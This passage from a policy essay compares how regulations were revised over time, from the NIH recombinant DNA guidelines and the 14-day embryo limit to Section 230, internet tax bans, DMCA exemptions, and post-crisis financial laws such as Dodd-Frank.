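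Environmental law added to NIH's work. Federal agencies must assess the environmental effects of their major actions, and NIH did not finish its assessment of the guidelines until October 1977. By then, opponents had filed two lawsuits. One tried to stop an experiment designed to measure the risk. Blocking it would have left officials with less evidence for revising the rules, but the court refused to do so.

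The new guidelines finally appeared in December 1978. They lowered containment for many experiments, exempted those that seemed safest, and set out a procedure for further changes. Anyone could propose a change, and NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting where the advisory committee discussed it and voted. The director then made a decision and published the reasons. Talbot reports in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the rules changed about every three months from then on.

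*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes how NIH relaxed its rules. In January 1980 it relaxed containment for some work with K-12, the strain used in about 80 per cent of all studies. It lowered requirements for other bacteria that November, and in July 1981 it exempted research with K-12. Some scientists wanted to go further, and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, jointly proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for a milder plan that kept the guidelines compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

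NIH also began a risk research programme in 1979 and updated its plan as results arrived. By then its approach fitted McCray and colleagues' definition of planned adaptation.

The contrast between the two periods is striking because the same agency held the power in both. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, suggests in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was the lack of a procedure for revising them, more than their strictness. He thinks that without one, proposals to revise the rules may have looked like attempts to violate them.

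### Sound management or luck?

Berg and Singer (1995) argue in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the process worked. Scientists were open about a possible danger, officials set strict rules and then relaxed them, and Congress never passed a restrictive law. Over the next 20 years, laboratories carried out millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Berg and Singer recommend the same approach for other uncertain hazards, instead of rules that are imposed only after a disaster or stay strict long after the risk has proved minimal.

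However, the safety record can't show that containment worked. Berg and Singer themselves say that those who thought the experiments posed no risk were right. If so, laboratories would have had much the same record without P4 cabinets. As Parson conceded, the good outcome may have been luck.

The evidence used to relax the rules is also disputed. The historian Susan Wright charges, according to Grist, that scientists chose their risk tests partly for political effect. At one planning meeting, a participant described the choice as "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright says that even the weakened bacteria caused tumours in some test animals, and that no major journal published the result. If she is right, officials relaxed the rules with more confidence than the tests justified. The later safety record makes it unlikely that they were badly wrong about ordinary experiments, but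 nobody had that record in 1979.

The restrictions still look like a sensible choice. As Walters points out, scientists in 1973 had no firm basis for estimating the harm, but they already knew that work with infectious microbes could endanger laboratory staff. A short delay was worth accepting to find out more. But strict rules can slow learning, and Fredrickson wrote in his memoir that the Asilomar rules had "paradoxically hobbled" efforts to determine the real risks.

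The major revisions all relaxed NIH's rules, so nobody learned whether the agency could have tightened them as easily. Tightening would probably have been harder, since by the early 1980s companies were using genetic engineering to make products and thousands of laboratories depended on it.

### What Asilomar left out

The Asilomar conference dealt with laboratory accidents. *CRISPR Democracy*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, criticises the organisers for excluding biosecurity and ethics from the agenda and for inviting too narrow a group. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

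Berg and Singer reply that they left out ethical and legal questions on purpose, because the meeting was short and applications such as altering human genes were still speculative. This is a fair defence of a three-day meeting about laboratory safety, but a weaker one of treating that meeting as a model for governing a whole technology, which is how many scientists have remembered it. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the meeting's lasting legacy as the idea of scientific self-regulation rather than any particular rule. Shobita Parthasarathy thinks this legacy may have made scientists less able to take the public's concerns seriously, in an editorial summarised by the Ford School of Public Policy in *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025).

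Deliberate misuse was the more dangerous omission. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, people at the time thought that the Biological Weapons Convention had largely settled the matter. The NIH committee used the same reasoning in June 1982 when it voted against banning the use of recombinant DNA to make weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the convention but secretly ran a large weapons programme that came to include genetic engineering. An NIH ban would not have stopped that programme, but the vote shows how a committee of experts on accidents could assume that another institution had dealt with deliberate misuse.

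The public got a say later, mostly by demanding one. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months, which Guston's citizens' forum on nanotechnology would have had no power to do. The council appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

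NIH also widened its own committee, from 14 scientists at the start to 25 voting members after the 1978 revision. At least six of the 25 came from fields such as law, public health and the environment. According to *CRISPR Democracy*, the new members probably did not change policy much.

### European law on modified crops

*CRISPR Democracy* also connects Asilomar's narrow agenda to the later disputes over genetically modified crops. The conference focused on containing hazards within the laboratory and did not consider what would happen when farmers planted modified organisms. The 1976 guidelines prohibited deliberate releases, but this only postponed the question.

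In 1990, the European Community adopted a directive that regulated crops according to the technique used to make them. Genetically engineered plants needed a safety assessment and official approval before anyone could grow or sell them, but conventionally bred plants with similar traits did not. Berg and Singer call this kind of distinction scientifically indefensible, because traditional breeding can introduce unknown genetic changes while engineering makes known ones. Defenders of the European approach reply that experience with a technique is evidence of its safety, and that many consumers want to know how their food was made.

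The European Union replaced the directive in 2001 but still regulated organisms by the technique used to make them. The new version exempted older methods that use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that newer gene-editing methods did not qualify for that exemption. A plant with one precise edit therefore had to go through the full approval process, even though a plant with the same change produced by radiation did not.

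To change this, the European Commission proposed a law on "new genomic techniques" in July 2023. The European Parliament agreed its position in February 2024, the member governments agreed theirs in March 2025, and negotiators reached a deal in December 2025, more than seven years after the ruling. Under the deal, edited plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding would escape most of the old rules, unless they were edited to tolerate herbicides. The Parliament and the member governments then had to approve the text formally.

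European law adapted more readily to political disagreement than to evidence of safety. In 2015 the EU let member states ban the growing of genetically modified crops on their own territory, which eased a political deadlock but settled no scientific question. If researchers had discovered in 2018 that an edited plant was harmless, its legal category could not have changed without a new law.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

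Britain set a fixed time limit for research on human embryos. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody should keep an embryo alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days. At about that point the embryo develops the primitive streak, a groove that marks where the body will form, and can usually no longer split into twins. In 1990 Parliament put the limit into law and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses each research project.

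For a quarter of a century the limit cost scientists very little, because they could not keep embryos alive for that long anyway. In 2016 two teams grew them for 12 or 13 days and stopped before reaching the limit. Pressure to move it then grew:

- In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growth beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work.
- In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days.
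- In late 2024 the British regulator itself supported 28 days.

None of these bodies could change the British limit, because only Parliament can. Parliament allowed new purposes for embryo research in 2001 and overhauled the law in 2008, but kept the 14-day limit both times.

The 14-day limit on embryo research settled a moral disagreement about how long embryos may be used. It was never meant to follow evidence about danger, so it looks poor when judged as an adaptive rule. Its supporters accepted the research partly because they trusted that the limit would not move. New data on embryo development can show what scientists would gain from extending it to 28 days, but not whether that gain justifies the change. The regulator can still adapt to new methods within the limit, project by project.

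### American rules on risky pathogen research

The United States has changed its rules on dangerous pathogens much more often. In 2011 the public learned that two laboratories had altered a lethal bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Such work is often called gain-of-function research. A first federal policy followed in March 2012. In October 2014, after several accidents with other pathogens at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and the coronaviruses SARS and MERS.

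That pause lasted more than three years, compared with seven months for recombinant DNA. NIH lifted it in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing risky proposals one at a time. Critics complained that very few proposals reached the reviewers. In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy that was due to take effect a year later.

On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to start, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. His order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement.

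These reversals had more to do with accidents, the Covid-19 pandemic and changes of president than with any measurement fixed in advance. Officials also had less scientific evidence to guide them. Microbiologists could test whether K-12 was harmless, but a virus altered to spread more easily may be dangerous because the experiment succeeded. Another problem was that each pause continued by default for as long as officials failed to agree on a policy.

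### Comparing the four

| Case | Time to first rule | Time to first revision | Who could revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | About 4 years after the first reported experiment | 2½ years, then about every 3 months | The NIH director, advised by a committee |
| European modified crops | About 7 years after the first modified plants | 11 years for a full replacement | The European Parliament and member governments, on a proposal from the Commission |
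| British embryo research | 12 years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation | 11 years for the permitted purposes; the 2008 overhaul kept the 14-day limit | Parliament |
| American pathogen research | Less than a year after the flu experiments became known | About 2½ years, to the 2014 pause | The White House and funding agencies |

Executive bodies were faster than legislatures at both making the first rule and revising it. This helps explain why Congress's failure to legislate on recombinant DNA turned out well. Members introduced 16 bills in 1977 alone, and none reached the floor of either house. If one had passed and fixed the 1976 containment levels in law, the exemption for E. coli K-12 might have needed another act of Congress.

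But the pathogen rules show that being able to revise rules quickly is not enough. An official with that power can also revise a rule for poor reasons, or suspend it and never finish the replacement. The NIH guidelines did better after 1978 because the decision-maker could act quickly but had to publish proposals, hear objections in public and explain the result, and because a research programme supplied evidence.

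### Why funding made control easier

The NIH guidelines worked without the force of law because most money for recombinant DNA research came from the federal government, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used the technique on two patients in Israel and Italy without authorisation. NIH had no power over hospitals in either country, but it penalised his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years.

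The field was also small. The people who called for the pause knew many of the scientists they were asking to stop, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that such close networks let researchers argue about danger in detail and with little inflammatory rhetoric. A scientist who ignored the pause would have struggled to hide it from colleagues or to publish the results. Public agencies also influenced people they did not fund. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, and firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted plans for large-scale production to the NIH committee. They had good reason to cooperate, because Congress was still considering regulating them.

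These conditions have since weakened. In 1986 the federal government spent $6.8 billion on health research and development, slightly more than industry's $6.2 billion. By 1995 industry was spending $18.6 billion and the government $13.4 billion, so the threat of losing a federal grant applied to a smaller share of the work.

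## Did it pay to leave the early internet mostly unregulated?

The American government paid for much of the early internet, as it had for gene splicing, but in the 1990s it chose not to control most of what people did online. That choice probably worked well for about a decade, because any detailed rules Congress wrote in 1996 would soon have been out of date. It looks worse after that, because nobody had set a date or a test for reconsidering it, and the companies that benefited grew powerful enough to defend it.

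### Section 230 and the 1997 framework

The most important rule grew out of two libel cases. In 1991 a federal court found that CompuServe, an early online service, was not responsible for a newsletter it carried but had not reviewed. In 1995 a New York court found that a rival, Prodigy, could be liable for a user's post because it screened its message boards and so resembled a publisher. A service therefore ran a greater legal risk if it removed offensive posts than if it ignored them.

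In 1996, Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post. According to Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026), the section also protects platforms that take down obscene, violent or otherwise objectionable material. A person libelled on a message board can still sue the author, but not the board's owner. The section has exceptions, including for federal crimes and copyright, but no expiry date.

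Other parts of the same Act made it a crime to send indecent material to children online. The Supreme Court struck down most of those provisions in June 1997, so judges as well as politicians kept the internet lightly regulated.

Five days after that ruling, the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. The *Framework* said the private sector should lead and warned that government rules were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". It opposed new taxes on online commerce and urged countries to rule out tariffs on digital goods quickly, before "vested interests form to protect those tariffs". President Clinton directed federal agencies to follow these principles (*Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997).

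The officials left themselves room to change course. They preferred to monitor experiments with electronic payments case by case, and hoped that companies would protect privacy voluntarily. They promised to "reevaluate this policy" if voluntary protection failed, but did not say when, or what would count as failure. Congress passed a law on children's data in 1998, but in March 2026 a witness was still urging senators to pass stronger privacy protections for everyone else.

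The framework called for preventing tariffs before anyone came to depend on them, to avoid lock-in. It did not apply the same reasoning to its own permissive rules, which would also gain defenders.

### Did light rules build the American internet industry?

The White House correctly expected online commerce to reach tens of billions of dollars by the turn of the century. American online retail sales alone passed $25 billion in 2000. American firms went on to lead search, social media and online shopping in much of the world, but it is harder to show that light rules were the cause.

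In the 2014 article *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, the legal scholar Anupam Chander argued that American law helped the country's internet companies succeed. He pointed out that American lawmakers and judges had limited companies' liability for what users posted and copied, and had kept privacy rules weak, while Europe and parts of Asia were stricter. American firms could therefore try businesses that would have been too risky elsewhere. This is plausible, since a site that receives millions of posts a day can't check each one for libel.

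Some of the best measurements concern privacy rather than liability. In a 2011 paper, *Privacy Regulation and Online Advertising*, the economists Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker used surveys of 3.3 million people to compare those who had seen an advert with those who had not. After European countries restricted the tracking of web users, banner adverts there lost about 65 per cent of their effect on people's stated intention to buy. Adverts pay for many free websites, so a strict American privacy law might well have slowed the industry, though the study did not measure how fast companies grew.

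Amazon, Yahoo and eBay all started before Section 230 existed, which is a reason not to give the law too much credit. They also had a huge market with one main language, plentiful venture capital, strong universities and an established software industry nearby.

Comparisons with other places suggest that legal protection alone does not explain the growth of large platforms. In 2000 the European Union gave platforms protection similar to Section 230 in the United States, though they could lose it if they knew about an illegal post and left it up. Europe still produced few large platforms. China produced several under heavy state control, but it also kept out many American rivals. Section 230 probably mattered most to businesses that relied on users' posts, such as review sites and social networks, and much less to online shops selling their own stock.

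### Why Section 230 is hard to change

At the Senate hearing in March 2026, members of both parties criticised Section 230, but most did not support full repeal. Senator Brian Schatz complained that platforms treat it "as if it is the only federal statute that must not be touched". This was a slight exaggeration, because Congress removed some of the law's protection in sex trafficking cases in 2018.

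Large platforms lobby to keep the law, but many small forums and the people who post on them have come to rely on it too. Critics also disagree about what should replace it. EMARKETER's *Section 230 reform gains momentum as legal and political pressure mounts* reports that Democrats want platforms to remove more harmful material, while Republicans accuse them of political censorship. So even if most members of Congress dislike the law, there may be no majority for any particular change, in which case the 1996 text stays in force.

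Some people oppose repeal on free speech grounds. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, fears that platforms would censor more to avoid lawsuits. So the law's long life does not prove that it was a mistake.

Courts have moved faster than Congress, though still slowly. Recent lawsuits blame the design of the product, such as features that keep teenagers scrolling, rather than what other users post. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, negligent. It awarded a young woman $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The day before, according to the ABA Journal, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering children. These verdicts came thirty years after Section 230, and Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes them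 as the first to hold technology companies even partly liable for such harms.

In August a federal appeals court let thousands of similar cases continue. Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reports that the court reasoned that Section 230 is a defence against liability and doesn't stop people from suing. The court did not decide whether the section covers product design. In *Section 230*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, Masnick and Beadon object that the law's main benefit was to get baseless suits thrown out early. They have a point, because a small forum could run out of money defending a case it would eventually win.

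Later that month, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the settlement equals about one month's revenue. Meta also agreed to cap the time children can spend on its apps each day and to stop sending them notifications during school hours. A legislature might write similar rules, but these bind only Meta.

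The verdicts and settlement do not measure the total harm. A jury decides whether a company injured a particular person, and researchers still disagree about how social media affects the average teenager. Billions of people have found these services useful. The better criticism is that Congress made no plan to study the effects while it held off on regulating. Section 230 came with no scheduled review and nothing like the EPA's particle research, so much of the evidence about the platforms remained with the companies that ran them.

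### Bills to end Section 230 on a set date

Some members of Congress now want to add the deadline that Section 230 lacks. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which ten senators from both parties introduced in December, would repeal the section two years after the bill became law. A House bill from the same week would end Section 230 after December 31, 2026, according to Legisletter's *H.R. 6746* (2026).

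Neither bill has got far. In March 2026 Roll Call reported that the Senate committee had not begun to amend and vote on its bill, and Cruz, its chairman, opposes both a sunset and a repeal. The Free Speech Coalition's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* lists no action on the House bill since its introduction. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Richard Durbin, one of the Senate bill's two leading sponsors, retires that month. Earlier proposals had used end dates of December 31, 2025 and January 1, 2027, and no law had been enacted by the first date.

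Narrower bills have done better. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that senators have attached one to the annual defence bill. It would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. In August a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act, but *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) notes that the House had passed its own version, and lawmakers must settle the differences.

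A sunset clause would require the platforms to win a vote to keep the current law, but its sponsors must first get the clause through Congress, where the platforms can block it. An expiry date would have been much easier to pass in 1996, because the companies with the most to lose from it were tiny or did not yet exist.

### The Audio Home Recording Act

Congress was less patient with home taping. In the late 1980s record companies feared digital audio tape, because a copy of a copy would sound as good as the original. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required digital audio recorders to include a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies. Manufacturers also had to pay record companies, musicians and songwriters 2 per cent of the price of each recorder, within limits, and 3 per cent of the price of blank media. In return, the act protected consumers from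 lawsuits over private copying.

Congress excluded ordinary computers from the definition of a recorder in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Within a few years, people were copying CDs onto their computers and swapping the songs as MP3 files. In 1999 an appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, because it copied music from a computer's hard drive. Napster, which let millions of strangers share songs, appeared the same year.

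*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) judges that the hands-off internet policy has held up better than the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, and uses the comparison to argue against regulating AI on the basis of forecasts. Congress did correctly expect mass digital copying, but it expected people to copy with digital tape recorders rather than personal computers. A definition wide enough to include computers would have put copying controls and a music levy on every one of them, which could have done far more damage than an obsolete law about tape recorders.

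The Act remains in force, but its failure did fairly little harm because people could use other equipment. It also created no powerful new industry with a reason to defend it. It differs from Section 230 in both respects.

### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

In October 1998 Congress barred states and cities for three years from imposing new taxes on internet access or special taxes on online commerce. States that already taxed access could continue. Congress wanted to protect a young industry while a commission worked out a lasting policy. The commission reported in 2000 but could not reach the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations on the main questions.

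Congress renewed its ban on internet access taxes in 2001, 2004 and 2007, and several times for short periods in 2014 and 2015. It missed the deadline twice, once by more than a year, and backdated that renewal to cover the gap. In February 2016 it made the ban permanent as part of a bill on customs enforcement, and gave the states with older taxes until mid-2020 to end them. The industry was no longer young by then, since nearly nine in ten American adults were online.

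The sunset clause did not end the privilege, just as expiry dates have seldom ended the tax extenders. One reason is that states and cities lost the revenue, so Congress could renew the ban without finding money for it in the federal budget. Lobbying may not explain every renewal, because the ban also kept a tax off ordinary people's bills.

The deadlines did give other legislators something to bargain with. Several senators tried to tie the next renewal to a bill letting states collect sales tax from distant online retailers. In 2016 they stopped resisting a permanent ban in return for a promise of a later vote on their bill. The bill never became law, and with the ban permanent, they had no deadline left to bargain with. In 2018 the Supreme Court gave states much of what they wanted.

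### Copyright exemptions that expire every three years

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 permanently bans people from breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, often even when they want to do something otherwise lawful. To soften the ban, Congress told the Librarian of Congress to consider exemptions every three years, with advice from the Copyright Office. Each exemption ends after three years unless the Librarian grants it again.

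This has caused trouble for mobile phone owners. Many phones contain software that ties them to one network, and an owner who changes it may be breaking a digital lock. In 2006 the Librarian of Congress granted an exemption for unlocking phones, after a phone recycler and others asked for one, and in 2010 renewed it for used phones. In 2012 the Copyright Office concluded that new phones no longer needed the exemption, because buyers could get unlocked ones and many networks would unlock a phone on request. The exemption therefore stopped covering phones bought after January 26, 2013.

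More than 114,000 people signed a petition to the White House in protest, and in August 2014 Congress restored the exemption, which let people switch networks with phones they already owned. The exemption was still temporary, so supporters had to make their case again in 2015.

Until 2018, supporters had to prove the need for every exemption again at each renewal. They had to gather new evidence, answer opponents and often attend hearings, and charities, small firms and law school clinics did much of this work. In 2010 the Copyright Office advised against renewing an exemption that helped blind people have e-books read aloud, because its supporters had not proved their case again. The Librarian overruled the Office and kept the exemption.

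In the 2018 round, the Copyright Office introduced a short renewal form. A supporter declares that the need for an exemption continues, and the Office relies on the earlier evidence unless somebody raises a serious objection. That year it backed every exemption for which it received a form. Supporters renewed the phone unlocking exemption in 2018, 2021 and 2024. An exemption still ends if nobody files the form, and anyone who wants to widen one must go through the full process.

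### Who gains from delay

| Rule | What happens if nobody acts | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Platforms keep their protection | Platforms, and users whose posts a nervous platform might remove |
| Audio Home Recording Act | The old rules for recorders remain | Almost nobody, because few people buy the recorders it covers |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act, before 2016 | States may tax internet access | States and cities that want the revenue |
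| Copyright exemptions | Breaking the lock becomes illegal again | Copyright owners and firms that profit from locks |

The side that a default favors can still lose. Delay favored the states in the tax case, but they lost because internet companies and their customers repeatedly got Congress to act. Phone owners had much less practice at lobbying and won in 2014 only after an unusually large public protest.

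A ten-year limit on Section 230 would probably not have ended it in 2006, when Facebook was two years old and few people had reason to object. Renewal would have been harder in 2016 or 2026, and the platforms' critics could have demanded concessions such as data access for independent researchers. A divided Congress might also have let the section lapse without replacing it, which would have hurt small forums more than Meta.

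Congress might have reduced that danger by adapting the 2018 copyright procedure. It could have made renewal nearly automatic while nobody had a serious objection, and required a full hearing and a vote once somebody produced new evidence of harm. Platforms would have had reasonable certainty in the early years, and parents or researchers with evidence could have forced a decision without first getting a law passed.

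## What does financial regulation show about rules written in a crisis?

Congress left the early internet mostly alone, but it tends to write financial law quickly and just after a crash. Laws written this way contain mistakes that can last for decades, which is a good reason to make legislators review them. But an expiry date will probably fall in a calm year, when banks still lobby and most voters have stopped paying attention. Congress loosened important financial rules in 2000 and 2018, when there was no banking crisis, which suggests a real danger that a review in a calm year would weaken the rules.

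### Romano's case for expiry dates

In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, the Yale law professor Roberta Romano (2014) describes a pattern in which Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when little is known about what went wrong, and therefore adopts ready-made proposals that may not fit the problem. The resulting laws have flaws, partly because financial markets keep changing. Congress then struggles to fix them because repeal is easy to block.

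| Law | Crisis before it | A disputed rule | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-Steagall Act, 1933 | The 1929 crash and the Depression | Ordinary banks could not underwrite securities | Congress repealed the separation in 1999 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom | Auditors had to check companies' internal controls | Congress exempted the smallest companies in 2010 |
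| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 | Banks with $50 billion in assets faced extra safeguards | Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018 |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act fits Romano's pattern well. In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, she points out that Congress copied the Act's rule on internal controls from a 1991 banking law without studying what it would cost companies of different sizes. Michael Oxley, one of the Act's two sponsors, said that with another chance he would have "provided a bit more flexibility for small- and medium-sized companies" (quoted in Blackman, 2011, *Regulating After Crises*).

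Dodd-Frank left many of the hard decisions to regulators by requiring them to write almost 400 rules. This could have given them time to learn, but the timetable was unrealistic. Romano reports that after four years, regulators had missed 45 per cent of their deadlines and finished only about half of the rules.

Her main remedy is a sunset clause that ends a crisis law after five or six years unless Congress renews it. The law would include criteria for judging its success, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for loans. A panel of independent experts would then recommend keeping, changing or repealing it. If the relevant committees did nothing, the full House and Senate would still vote on the recommendation.

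Romano would also let regulators waive a rule for some firms and compare them with firms still bound by it. The comparison could mislead, because the firms that find a rule most burdensome are the most likely to ask for a waiver. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* notes that she admits this problem and relies on the later review to reduce it.

### Coffee's reply

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, thinks expiry dates would make things worse. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) draws on the economist Mancur Olson and shares Kysar's view of who organises best. Investors and taxpayers are a large, scattered group. They defeat the financial industry only when a crisis makes them angry enough for politicians to organise them, and the industry regains its advantage once the anger fades, a cycle Coffee calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve".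 If he is right, a law that expires in a calm year comes up for renewal when its supporters are weakest.

Coffee accepts that crisis laws contain errors, but he thinks the industry gets the worst ones fixed quickly even when the law has no expiry date. Romano sees Glass-Steagall as a mistake that took decades to remove. Coffee sees its half-century of survival as evidence that a reform can last when the public understands it, and he points out that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, was already loosening it in the 1980s. He also cites the rule on internal controls as an example of prompt correction, but Romano objects that it took eight years and an act of Congress to exempt even the smallest firms.

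Coffee's evidence on bankers' pay is stronger. Before the 2008 crisis, large bonuses rewarded people for closing risky deals, whatever happened to the loans later. Dodd-Frank told regulators to restrain such pay. Coffee (2018) recounts in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* that regulators proposed rules in 2011 and a version in 2016 that was tougher in some respects, but had adopted neither when he wrote. The delay let the industry avoid the restraints without a repeal.

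Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers also lobby on financial law, in calm years as well as bad ones, and that businesses often disagree. She adds that if banks control the agencies, a public review in Congress should be harder for them to capture than meetings with officials. This is a fair point about how much the public can see, but it does not settle what happens if Congress cannot agree.

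If Dodd-Frank had contained a five-year limit, it would have expired in 2015 unless Congress renewed it. Republicans, nearly all of whom had opposed the Act, controlled both houses by then. They could have ended all of it by not renewing it, and President Obama could not have vetoed that. Romano's panel could have forced a vote on renewal, but it could not have guaranteed a majority. Because the Act was permanent, its opponents had to change it piece by piece, and in 2018, when they also held the presidency, they left most of it in place.

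*Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) found that crises in democracies had no significant effect on reforms that free up markets. This casts doubt on the general idea that crises make reform easier, and is a reason for some caution about Coffee's theory. But the study tests his theory only indirectly, because he is concerned with stricter regulation.

### The derivatives exclusion of 2000

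A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a debt. Some trade on public exchanges, while others, called over-the-counter derivatives, are private deals. In the 1990s, regulators disagreed about whether to supervise over-the-counter derivatives.

Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the agency that oversees derivatives, from 1996 to 1999. The CFTC had exempted many private deals from most of its rules in 1993, and large losses followed. In 1998 Born asked whether the market needed more regulation. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed, and other regulators opposed her and asked Congress to stop the CFTC from acting. *Foreword* (Born, 2011) gives her side of the dispute.

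That September the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. It held derivatives covering $1.25 trillion on less than $5 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue by 14 of the fund's trading partners. Despite this demonstration of the risk, Congress passed the temporary ban on new CFTC rules a few weeks later.

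In December 2000 Congress went further and removed most over-the-counter derivatives from the agency's control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, the law generally followed a report that a group of senior financial regulators had published a year earlier. The law was not a panicked reaction, and the regulators had time to think, but they still underestimated the danger.

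The market then grew more than sevenfold, to contracts covering $672.6 trillion in June 2008. That figure exaggerates the money at risk, because it counts the sums on which payments are calculated rather than the payments themselves. But the insurer AIG had sold $79 billion of protection against losses on risky mortgage securities without setting aside enough money to pay claims. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to rescue it.

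The official inquiry into the crisis called the 2000 law "a key turning point". Born served on that inquiry, and four of its ten members dissented from its report, so neither her account nor the finding is neutral. Bad mortgages would have caused heavy losses even with strict rules on derivatives. But if regulators had had records of derivatives contracts, they could have seen how much AIG owed and to whom.

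Congress made this mistake in a calm period and by loosening the law, so the case does not fit Romano's pattern. An expiry date would not have been a reliable fix, because a five-year limit would have brought the exclusion up for renewal in late 2005, when house prices were booming and AIG looked sound.

Congress did have such an opportunity. Romano describes the CFTC as a "sunset agency", because Congress authorises it for only a few years at a time, and she argues that the possibility of its expiry did not hold back innovation in the derivatives it oversaw. The 2000 law renewed the agency's authorisation until 2005. When that ran out, Congress kept funding the agency, and it passed the next renewal in 2008 as part of a farm bill. The bill tightened oversight of some electronic energy trading but left the rules for credit default swaps unchanged. AIG, which had sold such swaps, needed its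 rescue a few months later.

### The 2018 loosening and Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank imposed extra safeguards on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, because the failure of a large bank can bring down others. Almost everyone came to think the threshold was too low. In May 2018, Congress raised it to $250 billion with support from both parties, although the Fed could still apply stricter standards to banks above $100 billion.

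That same year, Coffee warned that the new threshold might be too high. He gave the example of Countrywide, a huge lender to risky borrowers before the 2008 crisis, which would have fallen between the old and new thresholds. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, was in that range too. Its chief executive had urged Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold.

The bank grew from under $60 billion in assets at the end of 2018 to about $209 billion four years later. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. More than nine-tenths of its deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover in full, so customers had good reason to take their money out at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

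The Federal Reserve (2023) put much of the blame on Silicon Valley Bank's managers and on Fed supervisors, who were slow to see the bank's weaknesses and did too little about those they found. It also criticised the looser rules, saying that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023). The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* rejects the criticism of the 2018 reform and blames inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises. Both accounts can be partly right, because rising rates caused the losses and a bank with more capital and cash would have coped with them better.

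The failure did undermine one argument for the 2018 law, that banks of this size did not threaten the financial system. Within two days the government used an emergency power, reserved for threats to the whole system, to protect all the bank's depositors.

The episode supports Coffee's view of who wins in calm years, though Romano could reply that a review in 2015 might have produced a more carefully chosen threshold. It also suggests a use for sunset clauses that neither of them emphasises. If Congress had put a five-year limit on the 2018 loosening, the looser rules would have expired in May 2023, about ten weeks after the bank failed, unless their supporters had won a majority to keep them. That timing would have been lucky, but an expiry date on a relaxation at least means that the industry has to secure its renewal.

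### Stress tests

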